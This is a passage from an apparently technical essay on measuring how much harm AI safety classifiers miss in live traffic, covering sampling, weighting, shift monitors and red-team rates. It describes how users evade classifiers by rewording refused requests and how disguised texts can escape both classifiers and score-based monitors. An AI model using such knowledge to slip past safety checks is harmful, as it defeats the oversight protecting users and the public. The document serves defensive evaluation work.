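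Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have a single clear minimum) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Their theorem covers the loss used in training and doesn't apply directly to a count of misses at a threshold. The right model of behaviour is also uncertain. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt show in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that perfectly rational and informed people would produce sudden jumps in the aggregate response, which researchers often do not observe.

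An FNR could refer to any of these equilibria, and its value could differ between them. The doubly robust estimate describes the texts from one period under one version of the classifier, when traffic may not have been at equilibrium. A company that reports the estimate should therefore give the dates and the classifier version.

How much people respond probably depends on what they notice. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the second, a filter cut the test group's views of offensive posts by 95%, with no detectable effect on how much its members posted or how often their posts were offensive. This is only indirect evidence about evasion, because the trials varied what people saw, not whether their own posts got through. Grüning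 and Katsaros also cite a Facebook study in which people became less likely to post similar comments after the platform removed one of theirs and notified them. Hiding comments without notice had no significant effect. A chatbot that refuses a request notifies its user immediately, and users who want to adapt can use that feedback.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, show what a guarantee would require. The company starts with a threshold so strict that it misses nothing, then relaxes it in steps. Before each step it labels a new sample from the traffic under the current threshold, and it moves only as far as this bound allows:

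observed error at the new threshold + sampling margin + τ × (change in threshold)

The last term, τ times the change in threshold, allows for people's response to that change. If a sample of harmful texts gives a miss rate of 6% at the new threshold, the margin is two percentage points, τ is 0.5 and the threshold moves by 0.02, the bound is 6% + 2% + 1% = 9%. It holds with the stated confidence only if τ exceeds the true strength of the response. Li and colleagues suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field, because its minimum safe value is usually unknown. Benchmark labels can't replace new samples of harmful texts.

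### Repeated attempts

Keeping a classifier secret does not stop people from adapting to it. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its outputs. Outsiders may not even need to understand it if they can keep trying different inputs until one gets through.

Suppose that, for every million texts in the example traffic, 100 additional people each reword a harmful request until it passes the classifier on the tenth attempt. They add 900 harmful texts that the classifier catches and 100 that it misses. The FNR falls from 29.5% to 24.6%, although all 100 people got a harmful request through.

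The FNR is a share of texts, whereas the company may care more about the share of people who succeed. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 29.5%, at least one of nine independent attempts succeeds 96% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. People who learn from each refusal succeed more often than the formula predicts, while others may succeed less often because the classifier recognises their request in any wording. Ten texts from one person also carry less information than ten texts from ten people, so a standard error that treats them as independent draws is too small. Resampling whole users corrects the standard error, but the FNR still measures the share of harmful texts that the classifier misses. To estimate the share of people who succeed, the company would have to link texts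 from the same person and know which of those texts pursue the same goal.

### What a monitor can see

A company can watch for changes in its traffic without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests monitors on four safety classifiers. The main monitor compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic).

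Each of 800 simulated streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts of a different kind, most of them harmful. In 694 streams (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. The other 106 cases were false alarms rather than missed changes, since the monitor eventually raised an alarm in every stream with a change.

This is much easier than finding evasion in live traffic, because all the texts after the change were of the new kind. When Leong mixed such texts with harmless ones, the monitor detected 80% of the changes only when the new texts made up about 20% of the stream. In a simulation, tests that add up small deviations could detect a share of 4% after about 930 texts. The disguised texts in the example make up 0.05% of the traffic.

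Waiting longer would not help if the disguise also makes harmful texts score like harmless ones. Leong ran the monitor on 22 texts, nearly all of which had fooled one of the classifiers, and the monitor missed the change in that classifier's scores in 38 of 40 runs. The runs reused the same 22 texts, so they show that the problem can occur but don't measure how common it is.

Varied but harmless traffic can also set off the monitor. When the harmless prompts came from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on these mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%. A company could set the threshold on its own traffic, but any evasion already under way would then be treated as normal.

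A second classifier that the attacker has not targeted gives more warning. In another of Leong's tests, 49 harmful texts got past the first classifier. One untargeted classifier disagreed strongly with it on 37 of them, and another on 46. The protection is weaker if the attacker has access to both classifiers. In a test with two closely related classifiers, 6 of 13 texts that both had originally flagged as harmful ended up getting past both. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor reads the classifier's internal activations, but they acknowledge that it too can miss a change that leaves its monitored rates the same.

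The unlabelled traffic therefore shows some kinds of adaptation much better than others.

| What people do | What a monitor can see |
|---|---|
| Write kinds of text that the benchmark lacks | Unfamiliar features, once enough texts have them |
| Make harmful texts look harmless | Fewer flags if they reword texts that the classifier used to catch; nothing if the harm is new and the disguise is complete |
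| Respond to an update | A change in flags or features after the launch, but not whether people stopped or evaded |
| Try until something passes | More flags, and clusters of similar texts if the logs link texts to accounts |

### Richer features and red-team items

More detailed features might reveal a disguise that the kind of text and the verdict do not. But if the benchmark contains no disguised texts, a feature that separates them from ordinary ones only turns the problem into a lack of overlap. That still helps, because the company can now see which live texts the benchmark doesn't cover. Suppose the feature picks out a group of 5,000 live texts that includes all 500 disguised ones, and none of the 5,000 has a counterpart in the benchmark. The FNR could then be anywhere from about 29.5% to 74%, depending on how many of the 5,000 are harmful.

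Rich features can also make the weights useless without any obvious sign. In Leong's tests of a related weighting method, a source classifier trained on full embeddings separated the two data sets perfectly for three of the four safety classifiers. Nearly every labelled text then received the minimum allowed weight. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which looks ideal but only meant that the weights were equal. Leong also tried reducing the embeddings for two classifiers with shifted data. For both, the weights were useful again at 32 dimensions but collapsed at 128.

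Another response is to add red-team items, which are texts written by people the company asks to attack its own system. These provide labelled examples of disguised harm, but they don't show how common such harm is in the traffic. Suppose the company adds ten disguised texts to the benchmark's 1,000 ordinary ones. With the kind of text and the verdict as features, the estimator would put the harmful share of unflagged ordinary live texts at about 1%. The estimated FNR would rise to 83%, although the true rate with one disguised text in 2,000 is 39.6%. Adding 500 such texts would push the estimate above 99%. Red-team items are useful for finding weaknesses, but they should be kept out of the sample that represents the traffic.

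Training the classifier on such items brings back the contamination problem, and the benefit may not extend to other texts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, the use of instructions within a text to take control of a model. Training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples written for the test, but the FPR on harmless security-related prompts from public collections stayed far above the 10% target. Shire and Kim caution that even these figures come from deliberately difficult texts and do not estimate the FPR in deployment.

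### Separating ordinary from adversarial traffic

The company could limit its estimate to people who are not trying to evade the classifier. If a is the share of harmful texts that come from evaders, then

FNR = (1 − a) × FNR for other people + a × FNR for evaders

In the example with disguised harm, a is 500 / 3,490, or 14%, and the classifier misses all of the evaders' texts. The 29.5% estimate is still correct for everyone else. But the company can't observe a, because successful evaders look like ordinary users. The evaders it catches are less successful, so a miss rate estimated from their texts would be too low.

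The formula can still be used to report a range. If evaders always succeed and send between 0% and 30% of the harmful texts, the overall FNR is between 29.5% and 51%. The split is more reliable when the company can define the groups in advance, for instance by type of customer, but a group with little reason to evade last month may contain evaders this month.

### Red-team success rates and worst cases

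A company might instead report how often its red team succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rate depends on the testers' goals, resources and information, the definition of success, and how the results of several attempts are combined. To measure a population FNR, the test would need to include goals and methods in the same proportions as live traffic, but testers usually choose them for other reasons.

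A red-team rate is also usually the share of goals achieved, each perhaps after many attempts, while the FNR is the share of individual texts missed. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of goals and another on 31%. The first method had 392 responses per goal, and the second had one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent responses is 98%.

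An attack on a whole AI system succeeds only if the classifier misses the request and the model gives a harmful answer. If the model refuses, the test records a failed attack even though the classifier missed the request. An automatic judge often decides whether the answer was harmful, and its mistakes affect the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with 80% accuracy on two systems could produce success rates of 46% and 60% when the true rate for both is 50%.

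Unlike the average, a worst-case FNR doesn't depend on how common each kind of attack is, but it is 100% if one disguise works every time, however rarely anyone uses it. It is more informative to measure how much time, skill and access a tester needs to get harmful content past the classifier. This describes the classifier's resistance to a certain kind of attacker, but does not estimate how much harmful content it misses in live traffic.

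Failed attempts to evade a classifier prove much less than a single success, which proves that a weakness exists. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still about 3% per attempt. That limit applies only to attempts like those in the test, so someone who knows a method that the testers did not try could succeed on the first attempt.

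## Labelling a sample of live traffic

All the estimates so far take their labels from the benchmark. If a company's staff are allowed to read even a few thousand live texts, the company can drop some of the assumptions that nobody can check. The benefit depends on which texts they read. Labels on flagged texts are almost enough to estimate the FPR, but the FNR depends on how many harmful texts the classifier let through, and those are much harder to find.

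### Labels on flagged texts

In the example traffic, 51% of flags are correct. If the company labels 1,000 flagged texts chosen at random, the 95% interval for this precision runs from about 48% to 54%. The FPR follows from it:

FPR = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − prevalence)

The company doesn't know the prevalence, but this has little effect on the FPR estimate while harm is rare. The FPR would be 0.204% if 0.3% of the traffic were harmful and 0.214% if 5% were. Sampling error in the precision widens the range to between about 0.19% and 0.22%. From the flag rate alone, the company could conclude only that the FPR is at most about 0.41%.

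The same labels show that the classifier catches about 2,109 harmful texts per million. If it misses M per million, then

FNR = M / (M + 2,109)

Labels on flagged texts contain no information about M.

### Looking for harm among unflagged texts

Of every million live texts in the example, 995,856 are unflagged, and 881 of those (about 0.09%) are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged texts would contain 0.9 harmful ones on average, with a 41% chance of containing none. In that case, the 95% upper limit on the FNR would be about 59%. If the sample contained one, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 72%.

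A simple random sample of all live traffic needs about 33,000 labels to contain 100 harmful texts. At a minute per text, one person would need about 14 working weeks to label them. The standard error of the FNR would still be 4.6 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 21% to 38%.

Because harm is so rare, the labels must also be very accurate. If raters wrongly labelled one harmless text in a thousand as harmful, they would add about 995 nonexistent misses per million texts to the 881 real ones, and the estimated FNR would rise from 29.5% to 47%. A second person can cheaply check every text labelled harmful, since there are so few. Rereading all the texts labelled harmless would cost as much as labelling them did, so harm that a rater overlooks will usually stay out of the estimate. The estimated FNR will then be too low if the classifier missed the same texts.

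### Sampling by score

The company can find more harm with the same number of labels by reading suspicious texts at a higher rate. Suppose a language model gives every unflagged text a second score, and the 10,000 highest-scoring ones in every million contain 700 of the 881 misses. The company draws its sample at random within each of three groups:

| Group, per million live texts | Texts | Labels | Chance of selection | Harmful texts found, on average |
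|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,144 | 1,000 | 24% | 509 |
| Unflagged, high second score | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 70 |
| Unflagged, low second score | 985,856 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.55 |

The raw counts would give a very low FNR because the company read flagged texts at a much higher rate. To correct this, it divides each label by the text's chance of selection, π:

FNR = (sum of Y / π over labelled unflagged texts) / (sum of Y / π over all labelled texts)

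This is inverse-probability weighting, which survey statisticians associate with a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. A harmful text with a 10% chance of selection adds 10 to the sum if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1. The average is also 1 for any other chance above zero, so a bad second score makes the estimate less precise but leaves each sum correct on average.

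With 5,000 labels, the choice of texts makes a large difference.

| How the company chooses 5,000 texts | Missed harmful texts found, on average | Standard error of the FNR |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all live traffic | 4.4 | 11.8 points |
| 1,000 flagged, 4,000 unflagged at random | 3.5 | 11.1 points |
| 1,000 flagged, 4,000 unflagged by second score | 70.6 | 6.1 points |

A simple random sample would need about 19,000 labels to match the last row. But about 90% of the remaining variance in the estimated number of misses comes from the low-scoring texts. The 3,000 low-scoring texts that are labelled are more likely than not to include no harmful ones, and each harmful one counts as 329 misses. If the other counts are as expected, the estimated FNR is 24.9% with no harmful text in this group and 32.8% with one. A company that finds none should report an upper limit, which is about 44%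 here, because the usual standard error would be far too small.

It is tempting to skip the low-scoring texts, since they yield so little. The estimate would then be 24.9% with an interval of about 20.5% to 29.3%, which just excludes the true rate. It would be further off if the second score had the same blind spots as the classifier. The most precise estimate of M in fact gives low-scoring texts about five times as many labels as high-scoring ones, although they contain only a fifth of the misses. The rule is to allocate labels in proportion to

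number of texts in the group × √(share harmful × share harmless)

A two-stage classifier already produces a suitable second score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system whose first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and which refused 0.05% in the end. A company with such a system could label a high share of the texts that the first stage flagged but the system did not refuse, and a low share of everything else.

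### Why known probabilities replace covariate shift

The factor 1/π has the same role as the density ratio, but the company sets π and so doesn't have to estimate it. Because the labels come from the live traffic, the company doesn't need the covariate shift assumption. It can therefore use them to distinguish the two versions of the example traffic, with FNRs of 29.5% and 69.7%, which look identical without live labels. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged live texts would contain 2.7 harmful texts on average in the first version and 14.6 in the second.

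Known selection probabilities also let the estimate account for disguised harmful texts, provided that a careful reader can see through the disguise. This is because a disguised text has the same chance of selection as any other text with the same verdict and score.

The guarantee covers only texts that could have entered the sample. If some customers' contracts forbid human review, their texts have a selection probability of zero, and the estimate covers only other customers' texts. Similarly, a sample from users who agreed to share their conversations leaves out those who didn't, probably including people who use a chatbot to plan a crime. If raters skip disturbing texts, the company has to replace the missing labels or estimate how often raters skip them.

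### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when a definitive diagnosis requires surgery or a biopsy. Doctors order the procedure for most patients who test positive but few who test negative. A study that counts only patients who had the procedure therefore overestimates both the test's sensitivity and its false positive rate. This error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983.

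Error rates computed without weights can be far off when reviewers label flagged and unflagged texts at different rates. Suppose a moderation team labels every flagged text in the example and one in a thousand unflagged ones. Per million live texts, the team would find 2,109 harmful texts among the flagged ones and an average of 0.9 among the unflagged ones it labels. Without weights, the FNR would appear to be 0.04%, and the FPR would appear to be 67%, because 2,035 of the 3,030 harmless texts with labels are flagged. Multiplying the expected unflagged counts by a thousand gives the true rates, an FNR of 29.5% and an FPR of 0.20%.

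Begg and Greenes assumed that the decision to verify a patient depends only on the test result and other recorded information, not on the disease. Random selection guarantees this, but labels collected in other ways may not satisfy it. If reviewers read unflagged texts only when a user reports them, harmful texts will be over-represented among the labelled texts. If users report 1% of the harmful unflagged texts and 0.1% of the harmless ones, a company that corrects only for the classifier's verdict would estimate an FNR of about 81%. Appeals can similarly bias the sample of flagged texts, because people whose harmless texts the classifier stopped may be more likely to appeal than people who knew they were breaking the rules.

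### Adding a label model

A company with live labels can still use its label model. The model-assisted estimator adds up the model's predictions over all the traffic, then corrects them with the labelled texts:

missed = (sum of m(X) over all unflagged texts) + (sum of (Y − m(X)) / π over labelled unflagged texts)

The estimate of the total number of harmful texts has the same form but also includes flagged texts. Both estimates use the doubly robust formula with known weights, so they are correct on average even if the label model is wrong.

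Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same idea. In its basic form, the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population, and the intervals are valid in large samples no matter how poor the predictions are. A random sample of live traffic avoids the bias that Lee and colleagues found when the labelled set had a different mix of answers.

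Landesberg and Narayan prove that when labelling is roughly uniform, the model-assisted estimator reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, so no other well-behaved estimator has a lower variance in large samples. In their experiment on chatbot answers, they ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly using true scores for 5% of the answers, at a fourteenth of the cost of scoring every answer.

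A label model helps much less with rare harm than with answer quality, where a cheap judge can predict much of the variation between answers. In the example, the second score puts four fifths of the misses in the top 1% of unflagged texts, but it explains only about 5% of the variance in whether an unflagged text is harmful, because 93% of even the top 10,000 texts are harmless. With 4,000 random labels on unflagged texts, the standard error of M is about 468 misses per million. Using the second score as a label model lowers it to 455, while using the score to choose which texts to label lowers it to about 257. A company with a good score and few labels should therefore use the score to choose which texts to label before using it as a label model.

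The benchmark is still useful for this, because the company can train the second score on it. The model can learn to recognize a kind of harmful text from the benchmark even if the benchmark contains far too many examples of that kind.

### The residual test

Live labels can also show whether a label model m(X) fitted on the benchmark works on the traffic. Landesberg and Narayan note that the average residual Y − m(X) over the traffic equals the true average of Y minus the average prediction, so testing whether the mean residual is zero tests whether the model gives the right prevalence. If the test rejects, either the covariate shift assumption has failed or the model fits badly, and the test does not distinguish between the two. Landesberg and Narayan advise keeping the model if it passes, and otherwise refitting it or not reporting an absolute level. In their experiment, three configurations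 passed and the deliberately poor one failed.

Errors can cancel out and leave a mean of zero. If a label model predicted 500 missed and 2,490 caught harmful texts per million, its total of 2,990 would be right, but its FNR would be 16.7% instead of the true 29.5%. A company that wants an FNR should therefore test flagged and unflagged texts separately. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a finer check, dividing the items into ten groups by score and looking at the residuals in each.

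The usual t-test is also unreliable when harm is rare. It divides the mean residual by a standard error calculated from the sample. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged texts contains no harm, which happens 41% of the time in the example, every residual is a small negative number. This makes the standard error tiny, so the test rejects even a perfect label model. The company should instead compare the number of harmful texts it finds with the number the model predicts, using exact probabilities.

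If the label model's prediction of 0.09% for unflagged texts is correct, a sample of 1,000 of them would contain four or more harmful texts only 1.3% of the time, and three or more 6% of the time. A test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% can therefore raise an alarm only if the sample contains at least four. The table gives this test's chance of detecting each of three changes that would leave the benchmark estimate at 29.5%.

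| Change in the traffic | True FNR | Chance of detection with 1,000 labels | Labels for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 disguised harmful texts per million | 39.6% | 5% | About 28,000 |
| Twice as many misses | 45.5% | 10% | About 11,000 |
| The scam in everyday wording | 69.7% | 72% | About 1,100 |

A sample of 1,000 labels is likely to reveal only a very large failure. Sampling by a second model's score could make a new harm easier to detect, but only if that harm gets high scores, and people who disguise texts from the classifier may also deceive the second model.

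A company that passes the test is still safer reporting the model-assisted estimate, which already includes the mean residual as its correction, with an interval that reflects how few live labels there are. The benchmark estimate has a narrower interval, but it would be too narrow because it leaves out errors too small for the test to detect.

### Refusal rates on Claude's traffic

Companies that publish figures from live traffic usually report flag rates, precision or agreement between two classifiers, not an FNR. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested classifiers that stop Anthropic's model Claude from giving out information about chemical weapons. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few extra refusals, the margin of error is about 0.17 points.

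The increase is in refusals, some of which may have been justified, although the paper presents it as an increase in false positives. Requests for help with chemical weapons are presumably so rare that nearly all of the 19 were false alarms, in which case 0.38% is a reasonable estimate of the added FPR for refusals. It may still understate how often the classifiers flag conversations, because it leaves out those that Claude would have refused anyway. Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

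The paper's figures on missed harm come from other data. The guarded system blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues built the attempts around ten questions about chemical weapons and kept only prompts that got harmful answers from a model without safety training, so the 5% that got through is a benchmark rate. The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on that prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked on nearly all the target questions.

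Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates on production traffic of 0.073% for their version of the older design, 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate systems, and 0.050% for the final one. One part of the paper describes all four as rates from the first week after deployment, but another says the 0.050% comes from a month of shadow deployment, which normally means running a classifier on live traffic without acting on its verdicts. The difference affects how long the figure will stay accurate, because users can adapt to refusals but not to verdicts that have no effect.

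Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025. But the older design refused only 0.073% in the newer measurements, so most of the drop must come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, policies or traffic. They set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused almost twice as large a share as the other. The two systems guarded different Claude models, so different users may explain part of the gap. None of these rates measures how much harm got through.

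### Recall against another classifier

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much harm is missed. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It returns a type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

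The 78% is recall measured against the stronger classifier, which serves as the reference. As with a verifier that shares the classifier's errors, harm that both models miss is left out of the figure. Let r be the share of all harm that the reference catches, and s the share of the remaining harm that self-assessment catches. If all the reference's flags are correct,

true recall = 0.78 × r + s × (1 − r)

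If the reference caught 70% of harm, the true recall could be anywhere from 55% to 85%, depending on s, the share of the reference's misses that self-assessment caught. The true recall would be 78% only if s were also 78%, the rate at which self-assessment caught the harm that the reference found. Because models tend to share errors, s is probably lower. If s were 30%, the true recall would be 64%.

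False flags by the reference distort the 78% in another way. If the reference flagged a harmless conversation and self-assessment correctly did not, the disagreement still lowers the figure.

Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If one of those methods had been used as the reference to decide which conversations were harmless, self-assessment's correct flags would have counted as false positives.

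Self-assessment could guide the sampling of live traffic. At the example's prevalence, only about 19% of the flags from a detector with a recall of 78% and an FPR of 1% would be correct. That is too low for automatic refusals, but the detector would make a good second score for sampling. To estimate the FNR, reviewers would also have to read some of the conversations that neither method flagged.

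### Comparing two classifiers

A company that only wants to know whether a new classifier misses more than the old one needs fewer labels. On the same traffic,

recall of the new one / recall of the old one = harmful items the new one flags / harmful items the old one flags

The total amount of harm cancels in the ratio of two classifiers' recalls, so estimating that ratio only requires labelling items that at least one of them flags. This avoids searching the unflagged items for harm, but it doesn't give either classifier's recall on its own.

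OpenAI published a comparison of this kind for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from images uploaded by users that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Images flagged by the new classifier were also about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags means 1.9 times the precision.

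False alarms must therefore have fallen by at least about 48%. If a quarter of the old tool's flags were correct, false alarms fell by 64%. The two tools have about the same recall, but that recall could be, for example, 90% or 30%. They may also find different images, in which case running both would catch more than either does alone.

Three companies that tested the classifier early reported different quantities. Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material, which measures precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's banning rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall only for the cases in SafetyKit's test.

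The classifier's model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, gives recall by group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The FNR was 38.7% for images tagged as Black and at most 15.5% for the other groups. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers release no comparable figures, and say the company should investigate the causes.

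These rates come from a test set, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude only that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the set reflects real cases. OpenAI evaluated the classifier on material from past cases, which somebody had already found. Such data leaves out abuse that every earlier method missed, and so does a comparison with a reference classifier.

Labels on flagged images would not reveal a gap like this, because precision can be equal across groups while recall differs. A company would have to sample unflagged items from each group separately. In the example traffic, a random sample of 33,000 texts contains 100 harmful ones, about 10 of them from a group that accounts for a tenth of the harm. The standard error of that group's FNR would be about 14 percentage points, so the sample could easily miss a gap as large as the one on OpenAI's test set.
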